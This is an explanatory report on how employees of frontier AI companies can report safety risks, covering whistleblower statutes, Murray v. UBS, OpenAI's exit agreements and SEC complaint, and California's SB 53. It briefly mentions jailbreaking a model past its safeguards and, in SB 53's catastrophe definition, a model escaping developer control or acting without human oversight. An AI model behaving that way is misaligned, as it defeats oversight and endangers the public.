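# How employees of AI companies can report safety and national security risks to governments

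## Reports, recipients and protection from retaliation

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer to someone able to act on it. The recipient may be inside the company, such as a manager or board member, or outside it, usually at a government agency. Employers sometimes retaliate against whistleblowers by firing, demoting or threatening them, or by taking away their shares. Whistleblower laws exist mainly to forbid this retaliation. Most of these laws are older than the AI industry and were not written for it.

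The mismatch became a public issue in 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the signatories complained that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

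### What staff can see

Most of what the public knows about a frontier developer's practices comes from the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 developers in 2024 on how much they disclose. The average score was 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what the companies did to reduce them. California and the European Union have since made some disclosure compulsory, but the published documents are still the companies' own accounts, and staff are often the only people who can compare them with what happened.

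Employees of AI companies sometimes see a crime. For example, an executive might tell investors that a model passed a safety test when the engineer who ran the test knows that it failed. That is probably securities fraud, and laws written long before the model existed cover it.

A broken safety commitment is murkier. Many developers publish a policy listing the tests that a model must go through before release, and an employee may watch the company ship a model without them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that such a release can be clearly risky, and contrary to the company's own policy, without violating any law. (California's frontier AI law, which came later in 2025, changed this for the largest developers.)

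Security is even harder to judge from outside. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the leading developers have several basic precautions in place, such as controls on who can access the weights and systems for detecting disloyal insiders. A developer's own security engineer can check, and might discover that hundreds of staff accounts could download the weights without setting off an alarm.

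A company may break no law by releasing a model with a dangerous capability. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, describes a hypothetical case in which internal tests show that a model will give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards). The company releases the model anyway. An employee who takes the test results to the government may have no violation to report.

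### Three questions to ask of any route

A report raises three questions: whether a law protects it, whether a competent recipient exists, and whether that recipient can do anything about the problem. A good answer to one implies very little about the other two. Most writing on AI whistleblowers concentrates on protection, which is natural because employees' jobs and shares are at stake.

Protection from retaliation depends on what a worker reports, who receives the report, and what grounds the worker has for believing it. For example, a worker may be protected when reporting a test result to a government agency but not when giving the same result to a newspaper.

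A competent recipient is a person or office that can receive a technical claim, understand it and keep it secure. LawAI recommends a designated government office or hotline for AI reports, partly so that information reaches the officials best equipped to handle it and partly because companies would then worry less about their trade secrets. Some staff do not know where to report. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI worker, asked about government channels, had "no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

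Officials who understand a danger may still have no authority to inspect the company, demand its documents or delay a release. The agency that handles a retaliation complaint may also not be the one that deals with the underlying danger. For example, a bank employee who is fired for reporting securities fraud takes his retaliation complaint to the Department of Labor. The department can help him get his job back, but a different agency polices the securities market.

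### How a retaliation claim works

Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where he wrote reports for customers on securities backed by commercial mortgages. Federal rules required him to certify that the reports were independent and reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a very strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and then recommended cutting his job. UBS fired him in February 2012. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, and a jury decided in his favor in 2017.

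To win, he had to prove four things, each as more likely than not. The Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) lists them:

- He engaged in activity that the statute protects.
- UBS knew about it.
- UBS took an adverse action against him, in this case dismissal.
- The protected activity was a "contributing factor" in that action.

Murray had complained only to his supervisor, and under Sarbanes-Oxley that was enough. Other statutes draw the circle of recipients differently.

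Whistleblowers can be protected even if they turn out to be wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of what an employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, and the law for federal employees has a similar rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) describes the test for federal employees as whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts available to the employee could reasonably reach the same conclusion. By that standard, a tester who misreads an evaluation keeps her protection if a careful colleague might have made the same mistake, but she probably loses it if she acts on a rumour.

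Employees can usually show adverse action easily. Sarbanes-Oxley covers discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment and other discrimination in the terms of employment. The parties more often dispute causation, because an employer rarely writes down that it fired someone for making a report.

Congress devised the contributing-factor test in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees, and then copied it into a series of statutes for private industries. Under the older law, a worker had to show that the report was a "significant", "motivating", "substantial" or "predominant" reason for the punishment. Under the newer test, the worker only has to show that the report was one cause among others. In Murray v. UBS Securities, UBS argued that Murray also had to prove "retaliatory intent", which the Supreme Court took to mean something like animus. All nine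 justices disagreed. An employer that moves a whistleblower to a worse job because of his report breaks the law even if it sincerely thinks he will be happier there. Justice Alito added in a concurrence that intent still matters in a narrower sense, because the report must have played some part in the employer's thinking.

Once the worker has shown this much, the employer must prove that it would have done the same thing had the worker never made the report. It must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a much more demanding standard than "more likely than not". UBS pointed to difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss in London, but the jury was not convinced. The Court advised applying the defence by changing one fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. UBS had offered a hypothetical in which a client leaves because of an employee's whistleblowing, so the employee has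 no work and loses his position. The Court answered that the right question is whether the employer would still have fired him if the client had left for some other reason. Similarly, an AI company that dissolves a safety team a month after a team member goes to a regulator would need strong evidence that it would have dissolved the team without the report.

Murray won a unanimous Supreme Court decision but later lost his award. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three appeal judges found that definition too broad and held that whistleblowing must actually cause or help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower. In that case the report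 affects the company's decision but doesn't make dismissal more likely. The ruling threw out a $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Murray asked the Supreme Court to review the case again, but the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) shows that it refused on November 24, 2025, nearly fourteen years after he lost his job.

The damage to AI workers may be limited, because the Second Circuit covers only New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Murray cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that use the "tends to affect" wording, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Second Circuit replied that none of those courts had considered whether the phrase belonged in jury instructions. The disagreement is still open, and the same facts could lead to different outcomes in San Francisco and Manhattan.

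### Anonymity, confidentiality and rewards

Anonymous whistleblowers do not give their name to anyone, while confidential whistleblowers give it only to the recipient, who agrees not to share it. Anonymous whistleblowers do not have to trust anyone to keep their name secret, but officials cannot easily ask them follow-up questions and have less reason to believe their reports. Neither arrangement may do much to hide the identity of an employee at a frontier developer. For example, if only six people saw a test result, a report that describes it shows that the source is probably one of those six.

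Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove, because a worker must show that her employer knew what she had done, as Murray had to show of UBS. If the employer correctly guesses that she made an anonymous report and punishes her for it, she must prove that it suspected her. Wilson and colleagues note that some state laws ease this problem by also protecting anyone the employer perceives to be a whistleblower.

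Protection from retaliation aims to restore a worker to her earlier position through reinstatement, back pay and compensation, while a reward pays her for information whether or not anyone retaliated. The best-known American reward scheme is run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers between 2012 and mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. It pays for original information that results in a successful enforcement action. Such a scheme would not pay someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there is no violation to enforce against.

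### Why lawful danger falls through

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States, largely for historical reasons. Congress first protected federal employees, in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. A U.S. Senate report on that bill observed that the whistleblower's reward is often "harassment and abuse". Congress then extended protection to private workers one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, sometimes after a scandal such as Enron. *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, an older Congressional Research Service overview, counted at least 18 of these statutes. Railways, airlines, nuclear power, food, consumer products and car manufacturing all have one, but AI development does not. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would create one.

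An AI worker therefore has to rely on a law written for another purpose. Sarbanes-Oxley applies chiefly to publicly traded companies and concerns fraud and breaches of securities rules. To use it for a safety concern, the worker must argue that the company misled investors about safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company built very dangerous models but made no public safety commitments, its staff would have no misstatement to report and so no protection under this law. Another federal statute forbids retaliation against people who give truthful information about any federal offence, but it does not cover safety concerns that involve no such offence.

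State law adds some protection. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation. Courts in 44 states recognise a "public policy exception", under which an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clear public policy. It is uncertain how much this exception helps whistleblowers. LawAI thinks whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety, but warns that even a lawyer will struggle to predict the result. Wilson and colleagues are less optimistic, and report that courts have required the worker to identify a specific statutory violation.

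Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A routine evaluation finds that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get round, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold concede that an enterprising prosecutor might successfully prosecute the company after a disaster, since some American criminal laws are very broad. But an employee deciding whether to speak up before the disaster cannot count on that. They compare the case to Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether such services were lawful, and by then the technology had changed.

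Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given immunity to a worker who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, provided the disclosure is "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A worker who reports a danger that breaks no law, and needs confidential test results to prove it, may have no protection from either dismissal or a lawsuit over the documents.

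LawAI points out that a statute protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's weights by hiring one employee who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These risks are good reasons to restrict who may receive a report, but weaker reasons to limit reports to lawbreaking, because a secure government office can receive a report about a danger that breaks no law without passing anything to a competitor.

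### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

US law protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a rule. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 protected disclosures of such dangers as well as of illegal conduct, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened those protections.

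A report of danger can be hard to distinguish from a disagreement about policy. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after talking to a *Washington Post* reporter in 2003 about the effects of thin staffing. The board that hears federal employees' appeals decided that her disclosure was not protected because it was a policy disagreement on which reasonable minds might differ. In 2008, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court above the board, ruled that the board had used the wrong test for a report of danger. The court focused on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how bad it would be.

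These factors suit some AI warnings much better than others. A tester with results on a named model that ships next week can point to a specific harm and a date. A researcher who believes that later systems may escape human control is warning of a graver harm, but its likelihood is disputed and its timing unknown. Bullock and Arnold expect that a law with this wording would probably not protect warnings about "highly speculative future harms". Reports of weak security around model weights also fit poorly, because theft by a foreign state is primarily a threat to national security, which the federal employees' standard does not mention. LawAI proposes adding those words in any law for AI.

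A few laws already apply the standard to private companies. Illinois law protects any employee who discloses, in good faith, that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that a federal statute gives similar protection to people who work for government contractors, and several frontier developers sell to the government. It is unclear whether the statute would protect a worker whose warning concerns a model that no agency has bought.

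## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the securities regulator

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign exit papers with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and a non-disparagement agreement, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. The NDA barred them from revealing confidential information, and the non-disparagement agreement barred them from criticising the company at all, even if they relied only on public facts.

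### The exit agreements

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to own it, and Silicon Valley companies very rarely take it back after that. But in May 2024, Vox published OpenAI documents, including a letter that gave former employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested shares. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

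One former employee found a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped warning that it could cancel his shares and instead told him that it would exclude him from future "tender offers", the occasional events at which a private company lets staff sell their shares. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so he would have had no obvious way to sell equity that was worth a great deal on paper.

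The contract also barred people who signed it from mentioning that it existed, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises AI company staff. Outsiders therefore learned about it only when somebody refused to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He did not sign the exit agreement. On May 11 he confirmed this in a comment on the forum LessWrong, and estimated that he was giving up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He still owed the company the duty of confidentiality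 he had accepted when he joined, so refusing to sign left him free to give opinions but not to publish internal test results.

Vox published its first article on May 17. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained the incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity. These documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling.

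On May 23, OpenAI wrote to its former employees and promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, which covered Kokotajlo. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception for agreements in which the company had promised not to criticise the employee. On tender offers, OpenAI told Vox only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change.

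The reversal was a company's promise, and Bullock and Arnold point out that it left the law where it was. Any frontier developer could still put a similar contract in front of its staff. A court might refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when the lawsuit would fail. (The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make it impossible to sign away the rights it creates.)

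Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones. AIWI cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that scores companies on whether they have stated that such contracts cannot block safety reports. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

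### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of them, all from OpenAI, withheld their names, and four of those six still worked there. In Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

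1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
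4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already agreed to most of the first request twelve days earlier. The fourth request is much harder for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other processes have failed. The signatories tried to soften it by agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first.

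The signatories addressed all four requests to companies and did not ask Congress for a statute. They had no way to make a company keep its word. The second request also depended on having a regulator to receive reports, but in 2024 no American agency had general authority over frontier models.

### The complaint

By July 1, 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the SEC, which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Their lawyer also wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and *The Washington Post* obtained the letter from a source in Congress.

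The whistleblowers' law firm, KKC, summarised the letter in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The letter alleged four violations in OpenAI's contracts. According to the letter, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The contracts also, it said, required staff to keep the terms secret, even though some were unlawful, and to give up any reward the government might pay them for reporting.

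The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make it tell past and present employees that they could report violations. No court or agency has publicly ruled on the complaint's allegations.

Politicians responded faster than the SEC. Five senators wrote to Altman in July, and on August 1 Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and how many employees had asked its permission to talk to federal authorities. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, in which it acknowledges that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC.

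The SEC has taken no publicly known action on the complaint, according to AIWI. The agency does not normally announce investigations, so it may have opened one and closed it quietly. A public case now looks unlikely. The law firm Debevoise writes in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC has moved away from cases about contracts that obstruct whistleblowers since the change of administration in 2025. The usual time limit for SEC penalties is five years, so if OpenAI stopped using the agreements in May 2024, an administration that takes office in January 2029 would have about four months to act.

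### Why the whistleblowers chose a securities regulator

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to enforce one, to impede such contact breaks the rule.

The rule suited the OpenAI complaint because the wording of a contract can be enough to violate it. The whistleblowers did not have to show that any model was dangerous or that anyone had lied to an investor. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline them for discussing the interviews without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not know of any employee whom the warning had stopped from speaking.

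Being a private company did not exempt OpenAI from SEC enforcement either. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers made nearly the same allegation against OpenAI.

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC, though. A contract that lets a developer's staff tell the SEC anything but forbids them to tell the Commerce Department about a dangerous model would comply with it. The whistleblowers wanted OpenAI's staff to be able to warn the government about AI, but under this rule the SEC could at most have secured the staff's freedom to talk to the SEC.

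### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Rule 21F-17 deals with contracts. A worker who has lost her job for reporting securities fraud relies on two other provisions, one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and one in Dodd-Frank. Trevor Murray sued UBS under the Sarbanes-Oxley provision. The two provisions overlap, but their differences can decide a case.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | Dodd-Frank (2010) |
|---|---|---|
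| Employers | Chiefly publicly traded companies | Any employer |
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
| First step after retaliation | A complaint to the Department of Labor within 180 days | A lawsuit in federal court, usually within six years |
| Back pay | The amount lost | Twice the amount lost |
| Contracts that force disputes into private arbitration | The statute overrides them | Courts have enforced them |

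In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court settled who must receive the report. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, but he did not tell the SEC. The company fired him soon afterwards. He missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank.

The justices ruled against him unanimously. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", and Somers did not fit the definition. He argued that another part of the statute protects disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley already covers, including internal ones, and the SEC's rules had supported him. The Court answered that the definition applies to the whole section, and that Congress had written it to encourage people to report violations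 to the SEC.

Companies generally want staff to raise problems internally first, and many employees prefer to do so. Under *Somers*, an employee who does that has no Dodd-Frank protection until she also writes to the SEC. If her company is private, she usually has no Sarbanes-Oxley protection either.

### An example

Suppose a frontier developer raises money with a document stating that outside experts test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. An evaluator there knows that the company cancelled the last round of tests and released the model anyway.

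To prove fraud, the SEC would generally have to show that the statement was false or misleading, that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. The company must also have made it in connection with the sale of securities. The evaluator needs only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, and a copy of the document next to the cancelled test schedule would probably be enough.

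The two sides would mostly argue about whether the statement mattered to investors. The company might say that investors cared about revenue and computing power, not about one evaluation. The SEC could reply that a model that helps someone build a weapon exposes the company to lawsuits and new regulation. The wording also matters, because somebody can check a claim like "outside experts test every model", while courts usually dismiss statements like "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone.

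Suppose she tells only her manager, and the company fires her. If the company is privately held, she generally has no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank. She might have one under state law, which in California protects employees who report lawbreaking to a supervisor. If the company's shares trade publicly, she has 180 days to bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. If she had written to the SEC before she was fired, she could sue under Dodd-Frank whether the company is public or private.

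### What changes when a company goes public

Anthropic's employees recently went from working for a private company to working for a public one. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective on November 18, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, called the offering the largest public offering on record.

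OpenAI remains private. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), it said on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted the registration document for a public offering. But Ortutay writes that it does not plan to go public until 2027. A confidential submission does not bring a company under the whistleblower provision of Sarbanes-Oxley. So an Anthropic engineer who tells her supervisor that her company's prospectus misdescribed a safety test now has a federal protection that an OpenAI engineer in the same position lacks.

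Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection already covers Google DeepMind's American staff, because it applies to public companies and their subsidiaries, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is public. Courts have generally refused to apply the protection to people who work abroad, so it may not help DeepMind's many employees in London.

A stock market listing also gives whistleblowers more to report. A listed company must publish a prospectus and then annual and quarterly reports, and each can contain statements about safety testing or security that an insider knows to be false. A listing also weakens the threat in OpenAI's exit papers to exclude former employees from tender offers, because they can sell their shares on an exchange instead. However, a company may still restrict sales for some months after the listing.

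### Trade secrets

An employee who reports fraud often needs to hand over documents that the company regards as trade secrets. Under the 2016 immunity (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)), the evaluator could give the cancelled test schedule to a lawyer, who could pass it to the SEC, and the company could not sue either of them under trade-secret law. If she later sues for retaliation, she can use the schedule in court as long as she files it under seal.

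Congress also required employers to mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but it cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who did not receive the notice.

The immunity has several gaps besides the one for dangers that break no law. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not have protected Kokotajlo if he had published OpenAI's internal documents on LessWrong. It blocks claims under trade-secret law but does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract. Rule 21F-17 fills that gap for reports to the SEC, but for reports to other agencies, the employee would have to persuade a court that the contract is unenforceable. The statute also does not protect someone who obtained the material unlawfully, so an engineer who breaks into a restricted server to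 collect evidence could still be prosecuted for the break-in.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly, either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of its office and given them to his lawyer. He asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case because of the immunity. The judge refused and ordered him to return the documents, because nobody had yet established what they were or whether the employee would use them to report a violation. An employee who takes a few relevant pages is in a much better position than one who downloads everything she can reach, particularly if the download includes model weights.

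### Tips and awards

An SEC award is 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects, and only cases with sanctions of more than $1 million qualify. A whistleblower who files anonymously through a lawyer can still receive one. If the SEC ordered the evaluator's employer to pay $10 million and collected all of it, her award would be between $1 million and $3 million. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% when that comes to no more than $5 million, so she would probably receive $3 million unless she had given little help, waited too long or taken part in the fraud. The fines against KBR and Monolith were far below the $1 million threshold, so a complaint about contracts alone may well earn no award.

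The programme is large, but it turns down most people who apply for an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, including about 12,000 from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. Whistleblowers put only 11% of the tips in the category for corporate disclosures and finances, where a false statement about safety testing would most naturally belong.

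The SEC's whistleblower awards have varied widely from year to year. The agency awarded $255 million in 2024 (Phillips & Cohen, *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*) and less than a quarter of that in 2025. It denied all 24 claims that it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*), but its awards for the whole year were more than double those of 2025 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

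The SEC is bringing fewer cases that could lead to whistleblower awards. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* puts the drop from the previous year at 22%. The SEC's leaders say the number of cases is a poor measure of their work. They have also named AI as a priority, but as of March 2026, Debevoise could find only one AI-related fraud case under the current chair, Paul Atkins.

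Awards probably have little effect on whether staff at a frontier developer report risks. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when OpenAI was worth about $80 billion. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and many of its employees presumably hold shares worth more than a typical award. For them, a rule that stops the company from interfering with their equity probably matters more than the chance of a payment several years later.

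### Dangers that investors were not deceived about

Someone who takes a safety concern to the SEC has to present it as a concern about what investors were told, and some of the worst dangers can't be presented that way. A company can release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous without saying anything false to anyone. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence alone is usually not fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule. A company can also correct a misstatement without removing the danger. If it warns in its next filing that it sometimes releases models without finishing their bioweapons tests, it is no longer misleading investors about that, even though the model it didn't finish testing is still on the market.

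Complaints to the SEC can cover more safety and security problems than they first appear to, because frontier developers make so many public claims about both subjects. In 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached in a campaign discovered in 2020, partly because employees' internal messages contradicted the security practices described on its website. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the claim about the website go ahead. An AI company that misdescribes the protection around its model weights might face a similar claim. However, the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case in November 2025, which suggests that it is currently reluctant to pursue such claims.

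Even a successful case would give the evaluator only part of what she wants. The SEC can demand documents, impose fines and make a company correct its statements, and it may share a tip with the Justice Department. It cannot order a safety test or delay a release, and its staff are mainly lawyers and accountants who would need outside help to judge whether a bioweapons evaluation was adequate. The securities route suits an employee who can point to a specific false statement and explain it to an official who knows nothing about AI. An employee who has only an alarming test result has little reason to send it to the SEC.

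## California's frontier AI law and its Attorney General

Two California statutes protect AI company staff who report problems other than investor fraud. Labor Code section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It imposed legal duties on frontier developers, so their staff have more violations to report. It also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law.

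### Reports of lawbreaking

Under section 1102.5, an employee can report to a government agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a violation of a statute, rule or regulation.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes two parts of the section that are particularly useful to them. An employer may not punish someone because it believes she has made a report or may make one, which helps a worker whose company guesses that she sent an anonymous tip. The protection also applies when reporting problems is part of the job, which stops a company from arguing that a safety evaluator was only doing what it paid her to do.

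In 2023, the California Supreme Court applied the section to a bartender who lost her job after telling her boss that he owed her wages. The court rejected a lower court's reasoning that she had disclosed nothing because he already knew. The ruling helps AI company staff because an employee may complain about a cancelled safety test to the same manager who cancelled it.

Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in lawbreaking. It forbids employers from retaliating against a whistleblower's family member who works for the same company, which matters in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. But it does not cover contractors or dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

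### The duties that SB 53 created

SB 53 made the largest developers' published safety policies legally binding. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. It must:

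- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it secures its model weights, and comply with it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments, and their results, when it releases a new model
- send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
- report certain safety incidents to the state
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

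Smaller frontier developers have a lighter version of these duties, without the framework.

Any California employee of such a company can report a breach to a government agency under section 1102.5, even if her job has nothing to do with safety. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes this as the law's major success. The evaluator in the previous section, whose company misdescribed its bioweapons tests, would no longer have to show that this mattered to investors.

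The law's weak point is that each company writes its own framework. A company can make vague promises that are hard to break, and it can drop a promise as long as it publishes the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned the governor's advisers that protecting reports of danger only when a company had violated its own policies would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 avoids the worst of this by also protecting some reports of danger that involve no violation, but most employees are protected only when they report violations.

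It is also not always clear which companies the law covers, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Kodama and Chen, writing the same week, treated Google and Anthropic as covered too. The number of covered companies has probably grown since then because companies have trained larger models.

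### Reports of danger

To report a danger that breaks no law, a worker must be a "covered employee", which SB 53 defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk has three parts:

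1. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
2. The harm must arise from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

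The third part leaves out a good deal. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticised an early draft of the bill for not covering a model that gives very effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The final text does not cover that model either. It also does not cover a model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid, because a person is directing the attack. LawAI adds that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times without ever threatening 50 in a "single incident".

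SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

An evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe that 50 people would die, not proof. A bioweapons result may meet that standard without difficulty, because a successful attack could easily kill more. The threshold will be a bigger obstacle when the likely harm is smaller or harder to estimate. The federal standard for government employees, which SB 53 otherwise resembles, has no minimum number of victims.

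Weak security around model weights could qualify because the definition mentions "storage", but the employee would have to explain how a theft could lead to one of the listed harms. She may find it easier to report that the company has not followed the security practices in its framework.

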